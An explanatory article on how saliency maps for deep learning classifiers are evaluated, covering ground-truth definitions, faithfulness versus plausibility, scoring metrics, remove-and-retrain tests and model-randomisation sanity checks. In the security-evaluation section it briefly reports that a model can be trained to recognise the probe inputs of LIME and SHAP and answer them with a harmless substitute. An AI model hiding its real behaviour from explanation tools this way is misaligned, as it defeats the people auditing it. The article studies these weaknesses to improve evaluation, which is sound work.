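# Ground truth for evaluating saliency explanations of deep learning classifiers

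## Saliency maps and the two meanings of ground truth

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph with a kind of animal, a film review as "positive" or "negative", or a function in a C program as "vulnerable" or "safe". Deep learning classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples by adjusting very large numbers of internal weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why a classifier made a particular decision. A saliency map is an attempt to explain one prediction afterwards by giving each part of the input a score, meant to show how much that part mattered. For a photograph, people usually display the scores as a heat map over the image.

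Engineers use saliency maps to look for faults in a model and to decide whether to trust it. But a wrong map can look as convincing as a right one, so researchers need a reference answer to test a map against. They call this answer "ground truth". Elsewhere in machine learning, the phrase means the correct label of an example. For saliency maps it has two meanings, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion.

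In the notation of *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026), a classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_D)$ and returns a score or probability for each class. An explanation usually concerns one class, so $f(x)$ will denote the score of that class. The saliency map is a vector $e = (e_1, \dots, e_D)$, and an explanation method is the procedure that produces $e$ from $f$ and $x$. The scores in $e$ are local, meaning that they apply to a single prediction, and the map for another input to the same model may be quite different.

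### The parts that receive scores

The obvious part of an image to score is the pixel. Single pixels mean little to a reader, so some methods score superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes one score per token as the most common form of explanation that highlights the input.

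A model also receives source code as tokens, but programmers look for faults by line. A vulnerability detector labels a piece of code, usually one function, as vulnerable or safe, but the label does not identify a line. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, therefore sum the token scores on each line and rescale the sums to lie between 0 and 1. When no token score is negative, as with attention weights, a long line can get a high total merely by being long. Other detectors first turn the function into a graph of connected program elements. For these, *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) starts from scores on the graph's edges, derives scores for the nodes and their tokens, and sums the token scores on each line.

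Network traffic offers the widest choice of parts to score. *The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (2026) distinguishes classifiers that read summary statistics of a flow (the packets of one connection), such as its duration or packet counts, from those that read the sequence of packets and those that read raw bytes. With raw bytes, the scored part may be a single byte or a multi-byte header field. *SoK* (2025), a review of encrypted-traffic classifiers by Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, groups hardware addresses, IP addresses and port numbers under "strong identification information" because they can directly identify a device, a user or an application.

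### How explanation methods compute the scores

The earliest methods for deep networks use the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_j$, which measures how fast the class score changes when $x_j$ changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that the gradient can be zero even for an input that affects the output. Their example is the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the network's only input gets a saliency score of zero.

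Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j} \, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the whole rise. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, but how they are divided among the variables can depend heavily on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each variable scores one half. With the baseline (1, 0), the first variable scores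 0 and the second scores 1. Both results are correct, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score back from the output through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. DeepLIFT instead compares every neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and attributes the change in the output to the changes in the input. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat relevance propagation as DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero.

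Grad-CAM is designed for convolutional networks, whose inner layers produce grids of activations over the image. For each grid in a late layer, it averages the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. It then sums the grids, weighted by these averages, and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, so it is enlarged to the size of the image.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the model's internals. It deletes random sets of words or greys out random superpixels, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the saliency scores for the words or superpixels.

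SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the input parts. For part $j$ and every subset $S$ of the other parts, one takes the change in output when $j$ joins $S$, and averages:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|! \, (|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \big]$$

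Here $F$ is the set of all parts, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the parts in $S$ are known. Each weight is the probability that exactly the parts in $S$ come before the part being scored when all parts are added in random order. Each additional part doubles the number of subsets, so practical versions sample subsets or exploit the structure of the model.

Learned-mask methods use optimisation to find a mask that covers as little of the input as possible while lowering the class score as much as possible. The covered region is the saliency map. Some researchers train a second network to predict such masks directly, which is fast but adds another model that needs checking.

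Finally, transformers, the networks behind most current language models, compute attention weights that determine how much each token draws on every other token. These weights can serve as saliency scores without extra computation, but researchers disagree about how useful they are. Sarpong and Commey summarise work in which quite different attention patterns led to nearly the same predictions, so a pattern is at best one of several possible explanations. Pintore and colleagues consider raw attention often unreliable and compute it alongside Integrated Gradients and a version of relevance propagation made for transformers.

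These methods can produce different maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. Someone with conflicting maps needs a standard from outside the maps to judge them.

### Task ground truth and model ground truth

One kind of ground truth is task ground truth, the set of input parts that make the label correct, such as the faulty line in a vulnerable function or the pixels that show a bird in an image labeled "bird". People can identify these parts without running any model.

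Model ground truth is the set of parts that in fact drive a given model's prediction, right or wrong. Two detectors with equal accuracy can have different model ground truths for the same function. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw this distinction and come down on the side of the model. For them an explanation method should describe how the model reaches its output even when the model depends on something it ought to ignore. They define the true importance of part $j$ by an intervention:

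$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j)$$

A large $g_j$ means that the model relies on the part. A value near zero usually means that it does not, but $g_j$ can also be zero when another part repeats the same information.

The word "without" in the formula is hard to apply, because a pixel has no empty state and a black patch is itself visible content. Similarly, deleting a line of code may leave a function that does not compile. If the output then changes, the cause may be that the altered input is unusual, an objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raised against tests that perturb pixels. Reliance should therefore be defined by changes that keep the input realistic. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues meet this requirement by building on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds by Hesse and colleagues in which the background behind a removed wing is known and the training images already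 include birds with missing parts. *SliceLocator* (2024) applies the same kind of removal to code, masking one line at a time and recording the change in the predicted probability of a vulnerability, but a masked function may not resemble anything in the detector's training data.

This kind of subtraction is also an explanation method, called occlusion, so the formula alone does not make $g$ a reference answer. We can treat $g$ as one because the removal is controlled.

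*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws an earlier distinction that is close to this one but not the same. It concerns how SHAP fills in absent features. Replacement values can be drawn independently of the features that remain, or they can be values that usually occur with those features. Suppose two features are strongly correlated and the model uses only one. If the replacements respect the correlation, the unused feature can still get a nonzero score, because knowing its value helps to predict the output. That score is true to the data, but it isn't evidence that the model relies on the feature, since changing that feature alone would not change the output.

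### Faithfulness and plausibility

Each ground truth tests a different quality of a saliency map. Faithfulness is the map's agreement with what the model relies on, and plausibility is its agreement with what should matter according to a person or a task annotation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must measure the two separately, and that human judgement can measure only plausibility. If people understood the model well enough to judge its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Correct labels cannot measure faithfulness either, because a faithful method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

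They add a thought experiment against testing maps by how well users perform. In it, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the classifier and would make better decisions, even though the maps had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

Plausibility is still useful. A map that highlights the faulty line helps a programmer find and repair it, even if the detector relied on something else. But it would be a mistake to treat that success as evidence of what the detector relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any map simplifies the model, so every method will be unfaithful on some inputs, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

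### A traffic classifier that has learned the server address

A classifier meant to recognise which application produced an encrypted connection cannot read the content. Wickramasinghe and colleagues point out that under TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's main encryption protocol, the only thing a model can learn from the encrypted data is its length. The designers therefore intend the classifier to work from packet sizes.

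Suppose whoever collected the training data recorded one application at a time, and each application connected to its own servers. The server address then reveals the label. It is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not part of the task. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, found such a shortcut in a public dataset called 5G Traffic. They trained a decision tree on only the server address, with flows divided at random between training and testing. The tree reached 0.999 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over classes with a maximum of 1. This result proves that a network given the address could succeed by using it, but does not show whether any particular network does.

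In an invented example, the classifier gives a flow a probability of 0.97 for "video call". Replacing the server address with that of a game server lowers the probability to 0.12. Restoring the address and substituting the packet sizes of a game gives 0.95. The drop in probability, $g$, is therefore 0.85 for the address and 0.02 for the packet sizes. The model ground truth is the address, while the task ground truth is the packet sizes.

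A map that marks the address is faithful but implausible, so an engineer might well discard it, thinking the explanation method has malfunctioned. If the map marks the packet sizes instead, it is plausible but unfaithful, and an engineer who accepts it will deploy a classifier that may fail when the application moves to new servers.

### When a map and an annotation disagree

In practice, the engineer seldom has those two subtractions. The engineer has an annotation that lists the packet sizes and a map that highlights the address. Either the explanation method failed on a sound model, or it worked properly on an unsound one. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving explanation method, so they derived Integrated Gradients from axioms instead. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) named this difficulty the blame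 problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) traces it to the annotation, which depends on the input and the label but not on the model. Two classifiers that rely on different features would therefore have their maps compared with the same annotation.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, set out the possibilities as four cases. Applied to the traffic classifier, with the address and the packet sizes as the only two parts, they are:

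| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on packet sizes** | Marks sizes and agrees with the annotation. The engineer rightly trusts the model. | Marks the address and disagrees. The method is at fault, but a sound model comes under suspicion. |
| **Model relies on the server address** | Marks the address and disagrees. The model is at fault, but the method may get the blame. | Marks sizes and agrees. Two faults cancel out, and the engineer trusts a bad model. |

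Agreement is no more conclusive than disagreement, because it occurs in two opposite corners of the table. A person who relies on how the map looks reaches the right conclusion only in the top left corner.

Pintore and colleagues describe a real case in which a detector based on CodeBERT, a language model for code, correctly labelled a function as vulnerable. The flaw is on line 4, but the highest saliency scores fell on lines 3 and 5. The researchers take this as a sign that the detector relied on harmless lines. It may have, but the scores would look the same if the detector had used line 4 and the explanation method had wrongly credited the lines next to it.

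Ribeiro and colleagues had more evidence about a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, yet LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that come from message headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These counts make it plausible that the classifier had learned a shortcut and that the map was faithful, even though an annotator who had marked the religious vocabulary would have scored the map as a failure. But the counts only describe the dataset. To show that the classifier relied on the word, one would have to remove it from a post and see whether the prediction changed.

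Akhavan Rahnama sees a contradiction in seeking the model ground truth of a black box, because if researchers could extract it, the model would not be a black box and nobody would need the saliency map. Akhavan Rahnama therefore prefers, with reservations, to test explanation methods on models simple enough to read, such as linear ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the trained network and simplify the data instead. Both approaches yield a reference answer about the model, but a method that succeeds on a linear model or a drawn bird may still fail on the network that somebody wants to check.

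## How saliency maps are scored, with and without a reference answer

Even when a reference answer exists, evaluators must choose how to score a saliency map's agreement with it. The choice matters because the same map can be perfect on one score and poor on another.

### Scores against a reference answer

Let $G$ be the set of parts in the reference answer and $T_k$ the set of the $k$ parts with the highest saliency scores. The pointing game considers only the single highest part. If that part lies in $G$, the map scores a hit, and the result for a dataset is the share of hits. Precision and recall extend the idea to the top $k$ parts:

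$$\mathrm{precision}_k = \frac{|T_k \cap G|}{k}, \qquad \mathrm{recall}_k = \frac{|T_k \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Precision is the share of the highlighted parts that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct parts that the map highlights. Relevance rank accuracy sets $k$ to the size of the reference answer, which makes precision and recall equal:

$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|T_{|G|} \cap G|}{|G|}$$

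All of these depend only on the order of the scores. Relevance mass accuracy also depends on their size. When no score is negative, it is the fraction of the total score that falls inside the reference answer:

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{D} e_j}$$

Intersection over union first turns the map into a set, by keeping the parts whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M_\tau \cap G|}{|M_\tau \cup G|}, \qquad M_\tau = \{\, j : e_j \ge \tau \,\}$$

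The fuzzy Jaccard score needs no threshold. It compares the map with reference weights $r_j$ between 0 and 1, usually 1 for parts in $G$ and 0 for the rest:

$$\mathrm{FJ} = \frac{\sum_j \min(e_j, r_j)}{\sum_j \max(e_j, r_j)}$$

A saliency map for a 20-line function with one vulnerable line might give that line 1.0 and each of the other 19 lines 0.3, so the right line ranks first by a wide margin. The minima sum to 1, because the reference weight of every other line is 0. The maxima sum to $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the fuzzy Jaccard score is $1/6.7$, or about 0.15. The table gives the other scores for this map and for a flat map that scores every line 1.0 and breaks ties at random.

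| Score | Example map | Flat map (expected value) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, top-1 precision, relevance rank accuracy | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Precision in the top 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Recall in the top 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Intersection over union, threshold 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Intersection over union, threshold 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fuzzy Jaccard | 0.15 | 0.05 |

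All of these numbers are correct. The map is ideal for a programmer who will inspect one line, because that requires high top-1 precision. It is much less informative for someone who wants to know which lines the detector ignored, because it gives every harmless line a substantial score.

Each score needs to be compared with a chance level, which changes with the length of the function. On a five-line function with one vulnerable line, the flat map has a fuzzy Jaccard score of 0.20. That is higher than the 0.15 of the well-ordered map on 20 lines, although the flat map contains no information. Recall in the top 5 is always 1 on the five-line function. An average over many functions therefore partly measures their length. This matters for vulnerability detectors because researchers have applied the fuzzy Jaccard score to them.

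Changing the threshold or rescaling the map can affect the score even more, though neither changes the model or the explanation method. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the example map's intersection over union from perfect to the chance level. Rescaling the map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest stays at 1 sets all the harmless lines to 0 and raises the fuzzy Jaccard score from 0.15 to 1.

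Many methods also produce negative scores, for parts that count against the class. One can drop the negative scores, take absolute values or keep the signs. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, keep them. They join four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic, with two photographs from the target class and two from other classes, and assume that the evidence for the class lies in its own photographs. Positive scores there are true positives ($tp$) and negative scores are false negatives ($fn$). On the other two photographs, positive scores are false positives ($fp$) and negative scores are true negatives ($tn$). With each symbol standing for the total size of the scores in question, the usual formulas apply:

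$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp + fp}, \qquad \mathrm{recall} = \frac{tp}{tp + fn}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{precision} \cdot \mathrm{recall}}{\mathrm{precision} + \mathrm{recall}}$$

Suppose a map has totals of +6 and −4 on the target photographs and +2 and −8 on the others. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60. Taking absolute values first would put 10 of the 20 units on the target photographs, making a fairly good map look no better than chance. Grad-CAM has no negative scores, so its recall would be 1 whatever it highlighted, and Fresz and colleagues report only precision for such methods. Their assumption about where the evidence lies can also fail. A classifier that associates grass with dogs may find evidence for "dog" in a photograph of a cow, and a map that marks the grass there would be faithful to the classifier.

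For source code, the result also depends on how token scores are combined into line scores. If scores are summed, a line of twelve tokens at 0.1 each (1.2) ranks above a line of two tokens at 0.5 each (1.0), but averaging reverses the order. With signed scores, two tokens at +0.6 and −0.6 cancel to zero, although the detector may respond strongly to both. Two papers' line-level scores are therefore comparable only if both papers combined token scores, handled signs and rescaled in the same way.

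### Criteria that need no reference answer

Most networks in use have no reference answer, so researchers score a map by properties they can measure directly. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, brought this approach to security, where explanation methods had received little attention. They rebuilt four classifiers from the literature. Drebin+ detects Android malware from an app's listed properties, and DAMD detects it from the app's bytecode. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker detects vulnerabilities in snippets of C and C++ code. They explained the classifiers' predictions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security that fits a mixture of linear models.

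They first checked whether the choice of method mattered, using the overlap of the top-$k$ sets of two methods $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathrm{IS}(a,b) = \frac{|T_k^{a} \cap T_k^{b}|}{k}$$

The overlap was often small. On VulDeePecker, every method produced a different top 10, so the researchers proposed six criteria for choosing among the methods.

Descriptive accuracy is a removal test. One sets the $k$ highest-ranked features to zero and records the remaining score of the originally predicted class:

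$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x) = f(x \mid x_j = 0 \text{ for all } j \in T_k)$$

A steep fall as $k$ grows counts in favour of the map, so a small area under the curve is good. Research on language models often uses a related pair of scores:

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness}_k = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } T_k), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency}_k = f(x) - f(T_k \text{ alone})$$

A good map has high comprehensiveness, because the model's confidence in its prediction drops sharply when the selected parts are removed, and sufficiency near zero, because those parts alone are enough for the prediction. A map can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and either word is enough for a "positive" prediction, a map that selects only "superb" has perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness.

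Descriptive sparsity measures how few features stand out. After scaling the scores to lie between −1 and 1, Warnecke and colleagues form a normalised histogram $h$ and compute the mass around zero:

$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(u)\, du$$

If this curve rises steeply near $r = 0$, most features have scores near zero and an analyst has few to review. For one malicious app, LRP gave 14 features a scaled score above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048 features a score above that threshold.

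The other four criteria reflect conditions in security work. A method is complete if it gives a usable map for every possible input. This is unrelated to completeness in Integrated Gradients, where the scores add up to a difference in output. A method is stable if repeated runs give the same top features, efficient if it does not delay an analyst's work, and robust if an attacker cannot slightly alter the input so that the map no longer reflects the prediction. The table shows averages over the four classifiers.

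| Method | Area under descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Area under sparsity curve (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

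Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP, or LIME when the model's internals are inaccessible. Completeness was especially difficult for the methods that only query the model. They learn from altered inputs that change the prediction, but most ways of deleting features from a benign app don't change its prediction. Only 31% of the benign apps in Drebin+ had at least 5% of their altered copies switch class, and SHAP sometimes returned a map of all zeros. No method was robust. An attacker can manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations by training a model to recognise the unnatural inputs these methods send and answer them with a harmless substitute classifier.

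The practical criteria give useful guidance, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness. An edge detector, for example, is fast and perfectly stable but does not use the model at all. Descriptive accuracy is the only one of the six that tests what the model relies on, and its design may favour Integrated Gradients. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients measures each feature's contribution relative to zero, and the test also replaces features with zero.

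Warnecke and colleagues also used the maps to look for faults in the data. According to the maps, Mimicus+ relied heavily on counts of JavaScript elements, which occur in 88% of the malicious PDFs and about 6% of the benign ones. An attacker might evade detection by avoiding or disguising JavaScript. In VulDeePecker, many semicolons, brackets and equality signs had high scores, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting. This suspicion is reasonable, but it depends on the maps being faithful, and the main evidence of their faithfulness is the removal test.

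### Removal and unfamiliar inputs

In removal tests, the model's output may change merely because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call this problem, raised in the previous section, the out-of-distribution objection.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. A ResNet-50 network, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the altered photographs, but the original network could not use it in that form.

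Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the top $t$ percent of pixels in each image with the mean colour, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better explanation method. They did this for removal levels from 10% to 90% on three datasets, training five networks each time. As controls, they added a random pixel ranking and a Sobel edge-detection filter, neither of which uses the model.

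The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

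On the photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking, and often did worse. (Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the input.) SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, did not help. But two closely related methods did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Integrated Gradients did best in the security study but no better than random here. The data and networks differ, so the two results do not contradict each other directly, but they show how much a method's ranking can depend on the test.

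### Objections to retraining

Retraining replaces the model under examination. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops after pixels are removed, those pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) defends retraining on the grounds that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers. *GANMEX* (2020) instead treats ROAR results mainly as an indication of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

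The traffic classifier from the previous section relied on the server address, although the packet sizes also revealed the application. A faithful map therefore marks the address. If researchers remove the address from all the data and retrain, the new classifier learns the packet sizes and stays accurate, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues expect such redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant features are gone. That drop would reveal redundancy in the data, but not which of the redundant features the original model used. Retraining traffic classifiers without certain header fields likewise gives researchers information about the dataset.

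Classifiers that behave alike may still rely on different features. In an experiment with another purpose, Warnecke and colleagues trained copies of Drebin+ and Mimicus+ on the originals' predictions and compared the LRP maps. The top 10 features of copy and original overlapped by about 0.7 for Drebin+ and 0.55 for Mimicus+. ROAR's new networks are not trained to imitate the original, so the assumption that they rely on the same features looks doubtful, to the extent that LRP is faithful.

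A second objection is that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole has the shape of a bird. In ROAR, this cue keeps accuracy up and makes the method look worse than it is. In tests that keep the selected parts and delete the rest, it makes a method look better. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that retrained models can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the locations of features.

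Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a third problem. They processed finished saliency maps without looking at the image, the label or the model, for example by blurring them. By a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, this cannot add information about the model. If $A$ is the original map, $\tilde{A}$ the processed one, $X$ the input and $Z$ stands for the model and the explanation method, then

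$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. A sound test of faithfulness should therefore not systematically prefer the blurred maps. Yet Gaussian blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. Another kind of smoothing did so in 74. On ROAD, a variant of ROAR intended to reduce its biases, the counts were 78 and 76.

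The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. On a dataset of bird photographs, networks retrained after a random 50% of the pixels were removed were still 71% accurate. When Song and colleagues removed the same share as one random rectangle, accuracy was 28%. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so scattered gaps are easier to fill in than a solid block. This may also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. As Hooker and colleagues noticed, these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels that were more scattered.

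Song and colleagues also construct a case in which a map becomes useless and its ROAR score improves. An input has two features, both fair coin flips, and the label equals the first. The map ranks either the first or the second feature higher, depending on the model. When it ranks the second higher, the label can still be predicted after that feature is removed. A fixed map that always ranks the first feature higher contains no information about the model, but removing its top feature always makes the label unpredictable.

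Another way to avoid the problem is to prepare the model for removals during its original training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to restore tokens that have been replaced by a mask symbol. Because the model has seen masked tokens in training, masking tokens later does not in itself produce an unfamiliar input. This helps only with models trained this way, and the patterns of masked tokens that an explanation method produces may not resemble the random ones used in training.

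### Randomising the model

Some tests alter the model instead of the input. A map that stays the same when the model changes completely cannot explain the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea. In the parameter test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own. In the data test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

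Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed the parameter test because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which explains why people had found them convincing.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With absolute values, the maps before and after randomisation stayed similar in rank order, and a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Someone could therefore mistake an unsigned heat map from a network with random upper layers for a real explanation.

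Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of the sanity checks depends on the task. Images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, contain nothing but the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and even a random network may do so, so similar maps do not prove that the explanation method ignores the model. They designed tasks in which the networks being compared should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the shape. In another, a network saw pairs of photographs, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed the check. The plain gradient also passed.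 The evidence consists mostly of example maps, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests for ranking methods. One common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

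$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Pure noise therefore gets nearly the best possible score, and noisy methods such as the plain gradient have an advantage over smooth ones.

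Binder and colleagues add that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the patch's score should be near zero before and after randomisation. ResNet-34 also has skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. Its class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so the model had changed less than the test assumes.

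They also report that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which do poorly in model randomisation tests, clearly beat the gradient-based methods in a removal test that covers patches with a blurred copy of the image. This evidence is weaker than their argument about noise, because a removal test without retraining is open to Hooker and colleagues' objection, and in ROAR guided backpropagation did no better than random. Neither group of critics disputes the original principle that a method whose maps never depend on the model is useless for finding the model's faults. However, how much a map changes is a poor measure of its quality.

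### Explanations that encode the answer

Some tests measure how well the selected parts of the input predict the label. A method can score well on them by selecting parts unrelated to the label, if its choice of parts encodes the label. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a medical example. A method examines all of a patient's data, then selects height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if a cold is likely. Neither is related to the diagnosis, but anyone who sees which one the method selected can predict the diagnosis as well as from the full data.

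They define this precisely. Let $v$ be a set of selected parts, $x_v$ the values of those parts, $y$ the label and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the method selects exactly $v$. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

This means that the method's choice of these parts gives information about the label beyond what their values give. In a non-encoding explanation, all the information the explanation gives about the label is in the values. The definition applies to a model as well as to a dataset if $y$ is the model's output instead of the true label.

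A method that encodes can still look sensible. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be three fair coin flips. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. A method that selects $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$ seems reasonable because it always shows the input that the label usually matches. But it never shows $c$, so a reader would conclude that $c$ is irrelevant. Someone who knows only the value of $a$ can predict the label correctly with probability 0.7. Learning that the method selected $a$ reveals that $c = 1$ and raises this probability to 0.9.

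Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives this explanation the best possible score. Once the selected coin is removed, the remaining two carry no information about the label, because $c$ only indicates which coin to look at. They find the same weakness in FRESH, another test based on removal and retraining.

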